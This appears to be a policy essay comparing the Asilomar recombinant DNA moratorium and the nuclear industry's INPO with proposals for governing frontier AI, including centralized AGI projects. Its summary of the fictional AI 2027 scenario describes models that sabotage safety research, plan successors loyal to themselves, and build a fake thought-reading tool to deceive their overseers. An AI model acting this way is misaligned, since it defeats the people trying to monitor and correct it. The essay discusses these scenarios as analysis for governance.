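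Congress did not pass a law regulating the research. Talbot counts 16 bills in 1977, and Fredrickson counts 12 over the two-year session. Some would have stopped all the research until someone had assessed the risk, while others would have licensed laboratories. Two major bills got through committee, but no bill reached the floor of either house. One dispute was over whether a federal law should prevent towns from setting stricter rules. Scientists, alarmed by the heavy penalties in some drafts, also lobbied hard against the legislation.

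New evidence supported them. In June 1977 a workshop of experts at Falmouth, Massachusetts, agreed that K-12 was harmless and that inserting foreign DNA could not turn it into a dangerous germ. NIH lowered many containment levels in December 1978. In January 1980 it relaxed the rules for K-12, which about 80 percent of studies used, and in July 1981 it largely exempted K-12 from them. By then David Baltimore, a signatory of the 1974 letter, wanted to make the guidelines a voluntary code. The advisory committee refused in February 1982, voting 17 to 3 for a version that stayed mandatory for institutions with NIH funding. Talbot wrote in 1983 that thousands of laboratories had made millions of recombinant clones without any demonstrated harm.

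The guidelines were loosened more slowly than they should have been. Fredrickson thought they needed revision within six months, but they barely changed for two and a half years because he had not included a procedure for revising them, and opponents then fought over what it should be. Anyone who writes rules for a fast-moving technology risks the same mistake. The case also can't show that the pause prevented a disaster, since one probably would not have happened anyway.

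### Why the restraint held

The scientists' sense of duty, which the National Library of Medicine partly credits, probably does not fully explain their restraint, because the same community was less reliable in private. In the early 1970s NIH asked researchers who wanted samples of certain hybrid viruses to sign a promise to take precautions, and Fredrickson notes that a number of them did not keep it. The moratorium was public, and the field was small enough for Berg to choose the guests at Asilomar himself, so a scientist who broke the moratorium would have had to face the others.

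Funding also mattered, though mostly later. Losing a grant was a heavy penalty, and reviewers saw an experiment on paper before it began, so both the penalty and the chance of enforcement in the race game were high. The 1974 letter carried no such penalty. In those first months, the need to publish probably did more to restrain biologists, because they earn credit for a discovery by publishing it. Anyone who ran a forbidden experiment would have had to keep it secret and gain little, or reveal it by publishing.

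There was also hardly any money at stake. Berg and colleagues wrote in 1975 that the techniques had no practical application yet, and only a handful of scientists from companies such as Merck and General Electric attended Asilomar. That changed quickly. By November 1977 NIH was working out a patent policy in *The Patenting of Recombinant DNA Research Inventions Developed Under DHEW Support* (1977), and in 1980 the Supreme Court ruled that inventors could patent genetically engineered organisms. A moratorium proposed in 1980 would have been much harder to sustain.

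Finally, the request was modest. It covered two kinds of experiment that any biologist could recognize, and it lasted seven months.

Frontier AI most resembles the recombinant DNA research of the 1970s in its small number of leading developers. The other conditions are less favorable to restraint. AI companies pay for much of their own research and can profit from a better model without publishing how they made it, so secrecy hurts them much less than it hurt a biologist. They would also be holding back products that already earn money. They seem more likely to keep to a short ban on one clearly defined practice than to a general promise to slow down.

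### What Asilomar left out

During the conference, a group of scientists called Science for the People circulated an open letter arguing that biologists could not regulate this work wisely alone, and that the moratorium should continue until the public had a say. The conference never formally discussed the letter. The 16 journalists present had agreed to publish nothing until the conference ended. An anniversary essay carried by the Center for Genetics and Society argues that this kind of self-regulation protected scientists' independence at first but eventually bred distrust. The fights of 1976 and 1977 support that view, although a more open conference might just have started them sooner.

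Molecular biologists also kept too much of the rule-writing to themselves after the conference. At Asilomar, Ephraim Anderson, a British specialist who had dealt with epidemics of intestinal infections, helped present evidence that K-12 was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria. But Fredrickson regretted that the biologists who wrote the guidelines lacked advice from infection experts, who had a better sense of how unlikely K-12 was to cause an epidemic. Consulting those experts would have made the rule-writers less cautious, which isn't what people usually expect from involving outsiders.

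The summary statement contains nothing about weapons or about altering human beings. The second omission is harder to excuse, because newspapers and magazines had been debating human genetic engineering for years, as *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* shows. Weapons were at least the subject of a treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, which came into effect a month after Asilomar, as *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) notes. In 1982 the NIH committee cited the treaty when it decided not to add a ban on weapons to the guidelines.

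In February 2025 about 300 people from six continents met at Asilomar for the fiftieth anniversary, with both biological weapons and AI on the program. AI came up partly as a danger within biology. The Los Angeles Review of Books' *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* warns that it could speed up the work of people who want to turn biotechnology into a weapon. Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* observes that AI is also one of the technologies that lead people to ask whether they are facing another Asilomar moment. An earlier comparison, cited in *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016), found that both cases involved new risks that were hard to reason about.

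According to *The Asilomar 2025 conference, a pipe dream* (Bossu, 2025), the 2025 participants did not produce a joint statement. They had no moratorium to end and many more subjects to cover, so the comparison with 1975 is loose. Still, Berg probably could not have got his agreement in four days if he had invited the public and put weapons and ethics on the agenda.

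## Three Mile Island: an industry that policed itself under a regulator

The biologists of the 1970s accepted rules before anything had gone wrong, but American nuclear utilities began to police one another only after an accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. The utilities already had a federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The accident did very little physical harm, but the NRC historian J. Samuel Walker, in *Three Mile Island* (2004), calls it the most important event in fifty years of American nuclear power regulation.

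### The accident and the Kemeny Commission

Early on March 28, the pumps feeding water to the second reactor's steam generators stopped. The reactor shut down automatically, and a relief valve correctly opened to lower the pressure but then stuck open. A light on the control panel led the operators to believe the valve had closed, and they cut back the emergency cooling water because they thought the reactor had too much. About half the core melted. The containment building kept in nearly all the radioactive material. *Three Mile Island*, a September 1980 review by GAO, Congress's auditor, cites several studies that found a negligible effect on the physical health of neighbors and plant workers, though the accident demoralized them.

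President Carter appointed the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, usually called the Kemeny Commission after its chairman, the mathematician John Kemeny. That October, it concluded that the fundamental problems lay with people rather than equipment. A shift supervisor told the commission that the control room had never had fewer than 52 alarms lit. The utility's quality reviews had also not covered the type of valve that stuck open.

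The commission criticized the NRC just as harshly, finding it so preoccupied with licensing plants that it had not put overall safety first. If a safety problem affected several plants, the NRC could label it "generic" and then license an individual plant without solving it. Regulation had been split from promotion in 1974, but an NRC commissioner told the investigators that the agency was still geared to nurturing a growing industry.

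Kemeny's commission wanted strict federal standards, but it also told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". The utilities had strong reasons to listen. They had ordered 237 plants between 1965 and 1978 and eventually cancelled 97, according to *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* (Ellis, 2015). Orders had begun to decline before the accident, but a second accident at any utility's plant could have closed plants that were already running, including those owned by other utilities.

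Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), based on more than a hundred interviews, is the best-known account of how the utilities responded. Rees found that each utility had behaved like an "island unto itself" before the accident, but that afterward they saw that any one of them could ruin the rest.

A shared reputation gives companies a reason to prevent accidents, but also a reason to hide how they happen. The owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, and the case began to expose bad practices at both companies. Other plant owners then pressed them to settle, according to Trout (2025) in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*

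The utilities shared liability as well as a reputation. A 1975 amendment to the Price-Anderson Act, the law on nuclear liability, requires every operator to help pay for a major accident at any operator's plant. Devanney, a critic of the NRC, calls this a suicide pact and credits it with the industry's decision to police itself. But the amendment was more than three years old when the accident happened, and the utilities had not yet set up a way to police themselves, so they seem to have acted on their shared liability only after an accident showed them the risk.

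### How the institute works

In December 1979 the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a nonprofit based in Atlanta. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which studied INPO in 2011 as a possible model for oil companies, reported that it inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years.

About 20 people carried out each inspection. A third were permanent staff, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from utilities other than the one under review, for that inspection only. They studied the plant's data for two weeks, spent two weeks on site, and took a week or two to write up and discuss their findings. They watched operators deal with simulated problems, and they avoided checklists, which INPO thinks encourage people to tick boxes. Borrowed inspectors also took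 what they had learned back to their own companies.

INPO then graded each site from 1, the best, to 5. Every November its president met privately with the chief executives of all 26 utilities and told them every site's grade. An executive whose plant had earned a 4 had to explain why on the spot. Other executives might offer to lend him staff. At the conference dinner, INPO named only the plants with a 1, and one former executive compared being named to winning an Academy Award. About 40 percent of sites got a 1, and between 10 and 15 percent got a 3 or 4. Michael Morris, chairman of American Electric Power, told Claims Journal (2010) that the chief executives' involvement was the key to INPO's success.

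Besides avoiding embarrassment, utilities had a financial reason to earn good grades from INPO. They jointly own an insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which covers damage to their plants and the cost of outages. It looks at INPO's grades and charges better plants less. It would probably drop a utility that left INPO, though none had left by 2011. INPO also pays its staff as much as the industry does, which a government agency can rarely afford.

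The inspections have since become less prominent. In the interview *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026), an INPO executive describes continuous monitoring, with four levels of attention. Just under 70 percent of stations need only the lowest level, and INPO wants to raise that to 90 percent by 2030.

INPO has no legal authority over reactors. The NRC licenses every plant and can fine its owner or shut the plant down. NRC official Michael King said at a March 2026 conference that the NRC checks whether plants comply with the rules, while INPO pushes them toward excellence (NRC, *Shaping a Resilient and Innovative Future for Nuclear Safety*, 2026). INPO had sometimes noticed that a plant was declining while the plant still met every federal requirement.

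### Peach Bottom

INPO's reputation for toughness dates largely from its dispute with Philadelphia Electric, which operated the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. Much of the story is in a confidential letter that INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to the company's board in January 1988. Philadelphia Electric's president forwarded the letter to the NRC (Austin 1988).

In December 1984, INPO's inspectors found clear evidence that the plant's performance was declining. They came back a year later and gave it a 5. Pate wrote to the chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low". He found the company's managers defensive and went to Philadelphia in April 1986 to complain in person. That June, the NRC fined the company $200,000 for a string of operator errors and a complacent attitude. INPO inspected again in October and improved the plant's grade from 5 to 4.

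According to the oil spill commission, a rating of 5 triggers a shutdown, but Peach Bottom stayed open for more than a year after getting one in 1986.

Reports from whistleblowers finally led the NRC to close the plant. Late in 1986 the company had hired six engineers from General Electric to make the control room more professional. They reported the operators' conduct to the company's managers, without result, and then went to the NRC. NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987) records that the agency heard on March 24, 1987, that operators had been sleeping on duty. A week later it ordered the one reactor still running to shut down within 36 hours. Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Plant Ordered Closed* reported that the sleeping had gone on for at least five months. It had therefore probably begun by the time INPO raised the grade, but a scheduled visit by a large team is a poor way to find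 out what happens on an ordinary night shift.

INPO mattered more after the shutdown. The company blamed the operators, and in August it sent the NRC a recovery plan without properly consulting a panel of industry experts that INPO had assembled at the company's request. Pate told a committee of the company's board that the company's basic approach to running reactors had not changed. In September the NRC's commissioners rejected the claim that the trouble was confined to the plant, and INPO gave Peach Bottom another rating of 5. In December the company let INPO read its internal interviews after Pate insisted. They included accounts of video games, rubber-band fights in the control room, and one time when everyone in the control room was asleep.

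In the January letter, Pate called the operators' behavior an embarrassment to the industry and the nation, and wrote that no one at headquarters had answered for it. He wanted the company to bring in outsiders and asked it to give copies of the letter to its insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC's chairman. Austin resigned on February 3, according to Three Mile Island Alert (2019), a campaign group. Trout, citing Rees, writes that INPO brought down the utility's top two executives by leaking damaging information to the NRC. Pate certainly used the regulator as leverage, but "leaking" seems the wrong word, since he asked the company itself to hand over the letter.

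The NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988) also blamed corporate managers for failing to identify and correct the problem. That August, the Los Angeles Times' *A-Plant Faces Record Fine of $1.25 Million* reported the largest penalty in the agency's history, along with proposed fines of $500 to $1,000 for each of 33 operators. By April 1989, when the NRC allowed a restart, the episode had cost the company about $250 million, far more than the fines, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*.

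In the race game, a penalty works if it is large enough and likely enough. At Peach Bottom, the NRC imposed the penalty. INPO was supposed to make a penalty more likely, but its private warnings changed little for more than two years, and the decisive evidence came from contractors. INPO's main contribution was its expert judgment that the executives were at fault, which the company found hard to dismiss because it came from its own industry.

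### Safety since the accident

American reactors have run much better since INPO's founding. Claims Journal reported that they ran about 60 percent of the time in the year after Three Mile Island and more than 90 percent in the late 2000s. The oil spill commission noted that automatic emergency shutdowns had become far less frequent and collective radiation accident rates had fallen sixfold since the 1980s. No American commercial reactor has had another meltdown.

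It is hard to tell how much of this INPO caused, because the NRC tightened its own supervision over the same years. Wellock's *Near Death* lists resident inspectors, regular assessments of each operator, a watch list of troubled plants, and special teams to diagnose their problems. Every utility belonged to INPO and answered to the NRC, so there is no comparison group. The stricter public rules may not have helped, either. Nichols and Wildavsky's *Nuclear Power Regulation* argued in 1987 that each new safety device interacts with the rest of a plant and can create new dangers.

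Weak demand for new plants probably helped too. Utilities that were building almost nothing could concentrate on the reactors they had, and their staff spent decades learning the same machines. A reactor that keeps breaking down sells less electricity, so utilities also profited from being careful, and the rise from 60 to 90 percent reflects good business as much as safety.

INPO's own leaders worry about the industry's growth. Jeff Place, the executive Gallier interviewed, warned that new projects could distract managers and threaten current performance. Robert Willard, INPO's president, told the NRC conference that the industry had never managed large-scale construction, major upgrades and high performance at the same time. This seriously limits what the nuclear example can show about AI, because AI companies are building as fast as they can.

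### Secrecy and the regulator's role

INPO reveals its grades only to the utilities' chief executives and site managers, though it tells the NRC about serious problems. In 1986 Peach Bottom's neighbors had no way to learn that the industry's own experts had put the plant in their lowest category. Executives may be franker in private, as the usual defense holds, but that is no reason to keep the grades from the regulator. The oil spill commission described formal meetings between INPO and the NRC four times a year, yet Willard admitted in 2026 that INPO had not been very open with the agency 13 years earlier, though he said it was much more open now.

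The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, has faulted both INPO and the NRC for being too easy on some plants, and has asked whether INPO can be impartial when the industry pays for it. Place answers that the chief executives on INPO's board expect it to be demanding. The Peach Bottom case partly supports him, because INPO acted against one of its own members, but it prevailed only after the NRC had closed the plant.

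Self-policing has gone badly where the government stepped back. The oil spill commission cites a voluntary program that the Securities and Exchange Commission set up in 2004, under which large investment banks assessed their own risks. The agency's chairman ended it four years later and called it "fundamentally flawed", after banks such as Bear Stearns had misjudged the housing market. Trout notes that some scholars think nuclear utilities stay committed to self-policing partly because they fear tougher regulation.

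At the March 2026 conference, officials discussed cutting back some of the NRC's oversight because the industry had performed so well for so long. Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, recalled finding that a utility had planned nearly a million dollars of work that would answer inspectors' questions but fix no violation. That is a good reason to drop pointless inspections, but if INPO works because the NRC backs it, the industry's record can't show that the NRC is no longer needed.

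The far worse accident at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, in April 1986 led INPO's methods to spread abroad. In 1989 operators founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) to share lessons and review one another's plants. Its members cooperate across political divides. People from its Atlanta center visit the reactors at Shidao Bay in China several times a year, though several utilities moved from its Moscow center to its Paris center because of the war in Ukraine. Governments responded to Chernobyl with treaties, including one on early notice of accidents and another under which national regulators meet in Vienna every three years to review one another's reports. Neither WANO nor the treaties give outsiders the power to close a dangerous reactor in another country, so WANO depends on peer pressure and each country's regulator. Three reactors melted down at Fukushima in 2011, 22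 years after WANO was founded.

### What AI companies share with the utilities

AI companies also share a reputation. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI products, argues that one disaster could shrink the whole industry and deprive the public of AI's benefits for a generation. Every developer therefore has a stake in its rivals' conduct. But each also has a reason to cut corners, because it keeps the profits from moving fast while its competitors bear part of the damage. Good intentions wouldn't fully solve this. If each developer decides alone whether a model is safe to release, the most optimistic one decides for everybody, and adding developers makes a mistake more likely.

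In frontier AI, as in nuclear power, a few companies employ many of the experts, and a government will struggle to match their salaries. An inspection body that borrows staff from the industry could help.

The utilities, however, were not competing for the same customers, so a utility in Georgia lost nothing by teaching one in Illinois to run its reactor better. Anthropic and OpenAI sell similar products to the same buyers, and an inspector who learns why a model misbehaves may also learn how its developer trained it. The oil spill commission expected that companies worried about their trade secrets would be wary of an INPO for drilling, and the Oil & Gas Journal pointed out that joint action by competitors raises antitrust concerns. INPO now has to negotiate nondisclosure agreements with some of the start-ups designing new reactors.

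Competitors can still cooperate. Airlines compete for the same passengers, but they know that one airline's crash frightens people away from all of them, and they lend resources to strengthen government oversight. They also have a regulator that can ground an aircraft.

American AI developers do not need a comparable license, and this may matter more than competition. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* finds scholars fairly optimistic about borrowing from nuclear safety regulation, for instance by requiring developers to show that certain risks stay below a set threshold. Someone must be able to stop developers that fail to show this. *Beyond Training* (2026), which compares ways of governing AI models while they are in use, rates self-regulation without an independent certifier as the weakest of four scenarios. Several of the technical checks it considers provide little assurance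 unless a trusted third party vouches for the results. The outside audits that companies accepted in the White House Accord of September 2026 could provide some of this independent verification.

Trout found in 2025 that AI insurance policies covered only small and medium-sized product accidents. He wants the government to require the leading developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through an insurer they own together. He thinks the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, might be the beginning of an INPO for AI but has a very long way to go.

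INPO's inspectors also knew what a well-run reactor looked like, because the industry used a few familiar designs. Methods for testing whether an AI model is dangerous are only a few years old, and the models change every few months. This rapid change would also make shutdowns more damaging. Peach Bottom's reactors were as useful after a two-year shutdown as before, but an AI model would be obsolete after two years out of service. The threat of a shutdown would therefore deter an AI developer more than it deterred a utility, but a regulator would find the threat harder to carry out, and the developer would fight it harder.

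## Designs for a joint government and industry project

The nuclear utilities kept ownership of their plants and answered to a regulator. Some people expect the US government to go much further with AI, by sharing decisions with the companies or by merging the companies into one national project.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known forecast of this kind in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the government would have some form of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of mental work. In a summary on the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's website (2024), he wrote that no startup can handle superintelligence. He was especially worried about China, and warned that American labs would leak key breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12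 to 24 months (Axios, *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*, 2024).

That November, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI (Hastings-Woodhouse, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, 2025).

*Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) checked the essay against events up to May 2026. Most of the technology and infrastructure forecasts it examined had come true or were on track, but most of the political proposals had made no progress. The labs had not merged, Congress had not spent trillions, and export controls had loosened. The government had also not used the Defense Production Act, which lets the president make companies accept defense contracts, to start a project. Some of Aschenbrenner's deadlines run to 2028 or later, so it is too early to call the political forecast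 wrong.

### The committee in *AI 2027*

The most detailed account of how joint control might come about is *AI 2027*, a fictional month-by-month scenario with two endings. Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues published it as a forecast in April 2025. They drew on about 25 role-playing exercises and comments from more than 100 people, and they recommend neither ending.

In the story, an American company called OpenBrain is a few months ahead of its rivals and uses its AI models mainly to speed up its own research. When OpenBrain shows officials its model Agent-2 in February 2027, someone suggests nationalizing the company, but the president's advisers warn him that this would ruin what makes it valuable. Chinese spies then steal the model, and the White House adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team. By August the government is wiretapping OpenBrain employees.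 It is deeply involved in guarding the models before it has any formal say in how the company uses them.

In September OpenBrain builds Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human. Its training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks, and rewarded honesty only where someone could check. The resulting model is misaligned, and it secretly plans to make its successor loyal to itself. The company's safety researchers have three pieces of evidence:

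- Adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 makes them better at some safety research. Noise should make a model worse, so Agent-4 may have been using some of its ability to sabotage the work.
- Probes, which are tools for detecting particular kinds of thought in a model's internal activity, keep flagging deception and AI takeover. However, the probes also give false alarms.
- Experiments on models that the researchers deliberately misaligned show that the company's methods could not reliably detect or remove such a fault. They don't show that Agent-4 has it.

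The researchers want to stop using Agent-4, but the company's leaders hesitate because the Chinese developer, DeepCent, is only two months behind. In October a whistleblower gives the researchers' memo to the *New York Times*. As at Peach Bottom, insiders' warnings have little effect until someone takes them outside the company. Congress issues subpoenas. The White House, which also fears OpenBrain's growing power, expands its contract with the company to create an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials. The White House also considers replacing the chief executive, but gives up after employees protest.

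The researchers tell the committee that years of progress now happen in weeks, and that the whole project depends on a model that may be working against it. Other researchers and executives reply that the evidence is inconclusive, and that the United States would lose its lead by slowing down unless it sabotaged the Chinese project or negotiated a last-minute treaty. The chief executive proposes continuing at almost full speed, with extra safety training and monitoring.

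The committee votes 6–4 in both endings, but in opposite directions, so two members changing sides would turn one result into the other.

| | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| **Vote** | 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 | 6–4 to slow down and reassess |
| **First steps** | Quick fixes that make the warning signs disappear | Copies of Agent-4 lose their shared memory, and outside researchers join |
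| **Next model** | Agent-5, loyal to Agent-4 | Safer-1, slower but easier to understand |
| **Result** | AI kills nearly everyone in 2030 | People survive, but a small committee controls the AI |

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the committee still meets but no longer knows what is going on. Agent-5 builds a fake tool for reading a model's thoughts. The tool gives accurate results in every test but wrongly reports that Agent-5's own thoughts are harmless. The committee sees only reassuring evidence and gives the model more and more freedom. When China offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a pause, the president turns them down because the United States is winning. In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs design a shared successor, supposedly to keep the peace, and in 2030 the successor releases biological weapons.

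In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the committee first cuts off the shared memory that half a million copies of Agent-4 have been using to coordinate. OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside experts, who put the same questions to isolated older versions of the model and get contradictory answers. This persuades the company's leaders to shut Agent-4 down. Its replacement, Safer-1, is still misaligned, but people can follow its reasoning because it thinks in English. It speeds up research only 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4.

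OpenBrain's lead is now shrinking. To protect it, the president uses the Defense Production Act to close the five next-largest American projects, with their leaders' consent, and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. Its share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20 to 50 percent. Within a few months, researchers find a training method that produces a model with the intended goals, and OpenBrain speeds up again.

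The vote therefore explains less of the difference than it seems to. Slowing down helped because the committee used the time to get better evidence and switch to a model people could understand, and because the merger made up for the lost time. The ending also depends on the alignment problem being solvable in a few months, and Kokotajlo and colleagues admit that their technical assumptions are optimistic. If a solution had taken five years, OpenBrain's extra computing power would probably not have been enough unless China had slowed down too.

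Some readers doubted that the committee could have cut off the shared memory. Agent-4 handles OpenBrain's cybersecurity, so it might have noticed the preparations, or swayed the vote beforehand by leaking embarrassing facts about members who favored caution. Defenders of the scenario replied that Agent-4 might be much better at research than at office politics. Another reply was that the objection might just mean the slowdown ending is less likely, which seems right.

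The scenario also assumes one clear leader. In early 2026 several American companies were close together, so AI Futures Project's follow-up, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), gives OpenBrain two rivals only a month behind. Such close rivals are a serious problem for the committee, which exists through a contract with one company and cannot slow the others.

The team chose 2027 because it was their most likely single year, not their median estimate. Eli Lifland's median for an AI that outdoes the best human coders was already 2030. In July 2025 they made the forecast a year and a half later, though they still considered 2027 a serious possibility. That December they corrected a mistake in how they had drawn one of the forecast's curves. Later dates make little difference to the argument about the committee, except that a government would have more time to design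 one before needing it. According to Rodriguez and Cox, *AI 2040: Plan A* has since set out what the team would actually recommend, a verified deal between the United States and China.

### Designing a project in advance

OpenBrain's committee is an improvisation in the middle of a crisis. Several proposals try to work out the arrangements earlier.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* proposes compelling the leaders of the top AI companies to cooperate in a joint venture under officials from the Department of Energy or another civilian agency. The venture would begin by writing national safety protocols. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) suggests a more gradual route for the United States and its allies. They would start with a pilot project, increase investment according to the results, and only then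 absorb the remaining private projects and seek agreements with adversaries. The gradual plan would let governments abandon a bad pilot before spending much on it.

Hastings-Woodhouse goes into the most detail about safety. She takes no position on whether the government should centralize AGI development, but asks how it could reduce the risks if it did. She notes that the Defense Production Act, read literally, might let the president take control of the AI chip supply, which would shut down private rivals without nationalizing them. Whether this would work without Congress or the courts is disputed.

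She proposes seven safety features: channels for urgent information, rules for pausing, a board with binding powers, auditing and risk monitoring, a division for geopolitics, a project on verification, and a plan for automated research.

Technical staff would report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, after each large increase in computing power, and whenever a model showed a capability on a list of dangerous ones. For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse points to CRITIC, a government system for urgent intelligence. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time that critical news took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than an hour. Staff who disagreed with a decision could take it to a panel anonymously, through a representative.

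Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run by contacting a designated senior colleague. That colleague would have no contact with the model, so it couldn't talk them out of the halt. Longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people, up to the board. The president could also order a halt. An hour's unnecessary pause would do very little harm compared with a model escaping control, though staff might use this power for sabotage. She also considers a weaker version in which staff could only request a pause.

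Congress would give the board its legal powers. Its members would be civilian experts in AI risk, and she suggests appointing them much as the government appoints members of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The technical team would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step is safe, at four points: before a large model's training began, after the first stage of training, before internal use, and before the model gained new permissions. A supermajority of the board would have to agree each time.

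These rules would have changed the story of OpenBrain. If a worried researcher had paused Agent-4's training, the board would have needed a supermajority to resume it. If that means two-thirds, six votes out of ten would not have been enough, and the four cautious members would have blocked it. The company's leaders would have had no vote, because the board consists of independent experts.

The auditors would check whether the project followed its safety rules and whether the rules worked. A separate team would estimate the probability of a catastrophe at each stage, because people who manage a risk may be tempted to understate it. The geopolitics division would also be separate from the teams building AGI, because those teams could exaggerate China's progress to justify moving faster. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that several Manhattan Project scientists later blamed their lack of caution largely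 on wrong estimates of German and Soviet progress.

Researchers at a national laboratory would develop ways to verify an international agreement, such as chips that block forbidden computations. They could work outside the project's strictest secrecy rules and even collaborate with other countries. The board would also limit how much AI models could speed up the project's own research. A 30-fold speed-up could require at least 30 times as many hours of human review.

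Nobody yet knows how to write a full safety case for a model much more advanced than today's. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that pauses are therefore likely and that following her rules would delay AGI. A government that had taken over the industry to beat China might find this delay hard to accept, and could ask Congress to weaken the board.

### One project or several

Many supporters of a single project worry most about theft. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) concludes that China has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier lab. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND finding that, without the government's help, companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing a model.

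That is a good argument for government help but a weaker one for merging the companies. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* points out that one project would have fewer systems to protect but not necessarily fewer components. The government could help several companies with security, and a single large project might provoke bigger and earlier attacks. In *AI 2027*, the spies steal Agent-2 from the company that works most closely with the government.

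The other main attraction of a single project is that it would have no domestic rivals. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, adding more teams increases the danger in many cases. Hastings-Woodhouse adds that one project could set a single threshold for pausing without the risk that a less careful company would overtake it. By contrast, Anthropic's safety policy of October 2024 allowed the company to lower its safeguards in that situation.

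But a merger could make the race with China worse. In the slowdown ending, the merger gives OpenBrain five times DeepCent's computing power, and Chinese leaders consider going to war if they can't get a mutual slowdown. Supporters reply that a large lead gives a careful project time for safety work. This is true only if the people in charge use the lead that way. OpenBrain's leaders do so for a few months, and then the president adopts a strategy called "We win, they lose".

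It is also unclear whether a merger would speed up AI development. The Manhattan Project sped up work on the bomb because little had been done before, whereas AI companies were already spending enormous sums. Reorganization and security checks might slow everyone down after a merger. People who want a slowdown might welcome that, and one project is probably easier to stop than five.

The most serious objection is that a single project would concentrate power. Making an AI model reliably follow orders doesn't settle whose orders it should follow. *AI 2027* describes how a few insiders could secretly train a model to be loyal to them and have it pass that loyalty on to its successors. A president could also openly claim the right to command the model. If soldiers, police and officials were mostly AI models, whoever controlled the models would no longer need many other people to cooperate.

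After the merger, OpenBrain's committee has five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the president. The full committee must approve any change to the document that sets out the AI's intended goals, and every member can read the records of how the others use the AI. These safeguards have some effect. In the 2028 election both parties get about the same help from the AI, partly because committee members fear that someone would expose favoritism. But voters never chose the committee, and the scenario leaves open whether it eventually hands its power to Congress or keeps it indefinitely.

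Defenders of centralization can answer that a handful of companies already hold this power, as Hastings-Woodhouse notes. If one company pulled far ahead of the others, its chief executive might end up as powerful as the committee, without any government officials involved. That is a fair point, but rival companies can check one another. A merger removes that check immediately, while the safeguards meant to replace it are untested. In the story, the committee stays fairly honest because its members distrust one another, but their distrust would not restrain a president who could replace them all.

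An international project might spread power more widely. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* favors a multinational project with a monopoly on AGI. It argues that such a project would also make it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship, partly because the median leader of a group of democracies is less likely to want authoritarian rule than a leader picked at random. However, the leading country would have to give up some control of its most valuable technology, and in 1946 the United States was unwilling to do that on terms the Soviet Union would accept.

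A national project might also lose many of the people it needs. In AI 2027, when the government requires security clearances at the fictional company OpenBrain, the company sidelines or fires some foreigners, people with suspect political views, and employees who sympathize with AI safety and might leak information. The loss is modest in the story because AI models already do most of the work. But it weakens oversight, because the employees most likely to spot a dangerous model are among those sidelined or fired. A government could keep more of them by paying industry salaries, as the nuclear industry's safety body, INPO, does, and by protecting whistleblowers.

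### Owning shares and controlling decisions

In 2026 American politicians began to discuss public ownership of AI companies, though mostly as a way to share profits. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promoted the idea to the Trump administration over the previous year, according to Axios' *Trump* (2026). On June 5 President Trump told reporters that taking stakes in the companies "almost becomes a partnership with the American public" and would make people rich. The stakes under discussion ranged from 1 to 5 percent. In July the Financial Times reported that Altman wanted each leading AI company to give the government a 5 percent stake, according to Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026).

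Senator Bernie Sanders wanted much more. According to his office, on June 18 he introduced the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which would give the public half of the largest AI companies. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reported that companies with more than $200 million in annual sales would pay a one-time tax in shares, and that a Republican Congress was unlikely to pass the bill. Sanders estimated that the fund would be worth about $7 trillion. According to Newsday (2026), it would pay out 5 percent of that a year, or $350 billion, which is slightly more than $1,000 per American.

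These plans would give the government very different amounts of control:

| Arrangement | Public ownership | Public control |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes under discussion in June 2026 | 1–5 percent | Little, unless the shares have special rights |
| Sanders's bill | 50 percent | Votes and board seats |
| National laboratories | 100 percent | Congress and public managers |
| The committee in *AI 2027* | None | Some of the votes on using a model |

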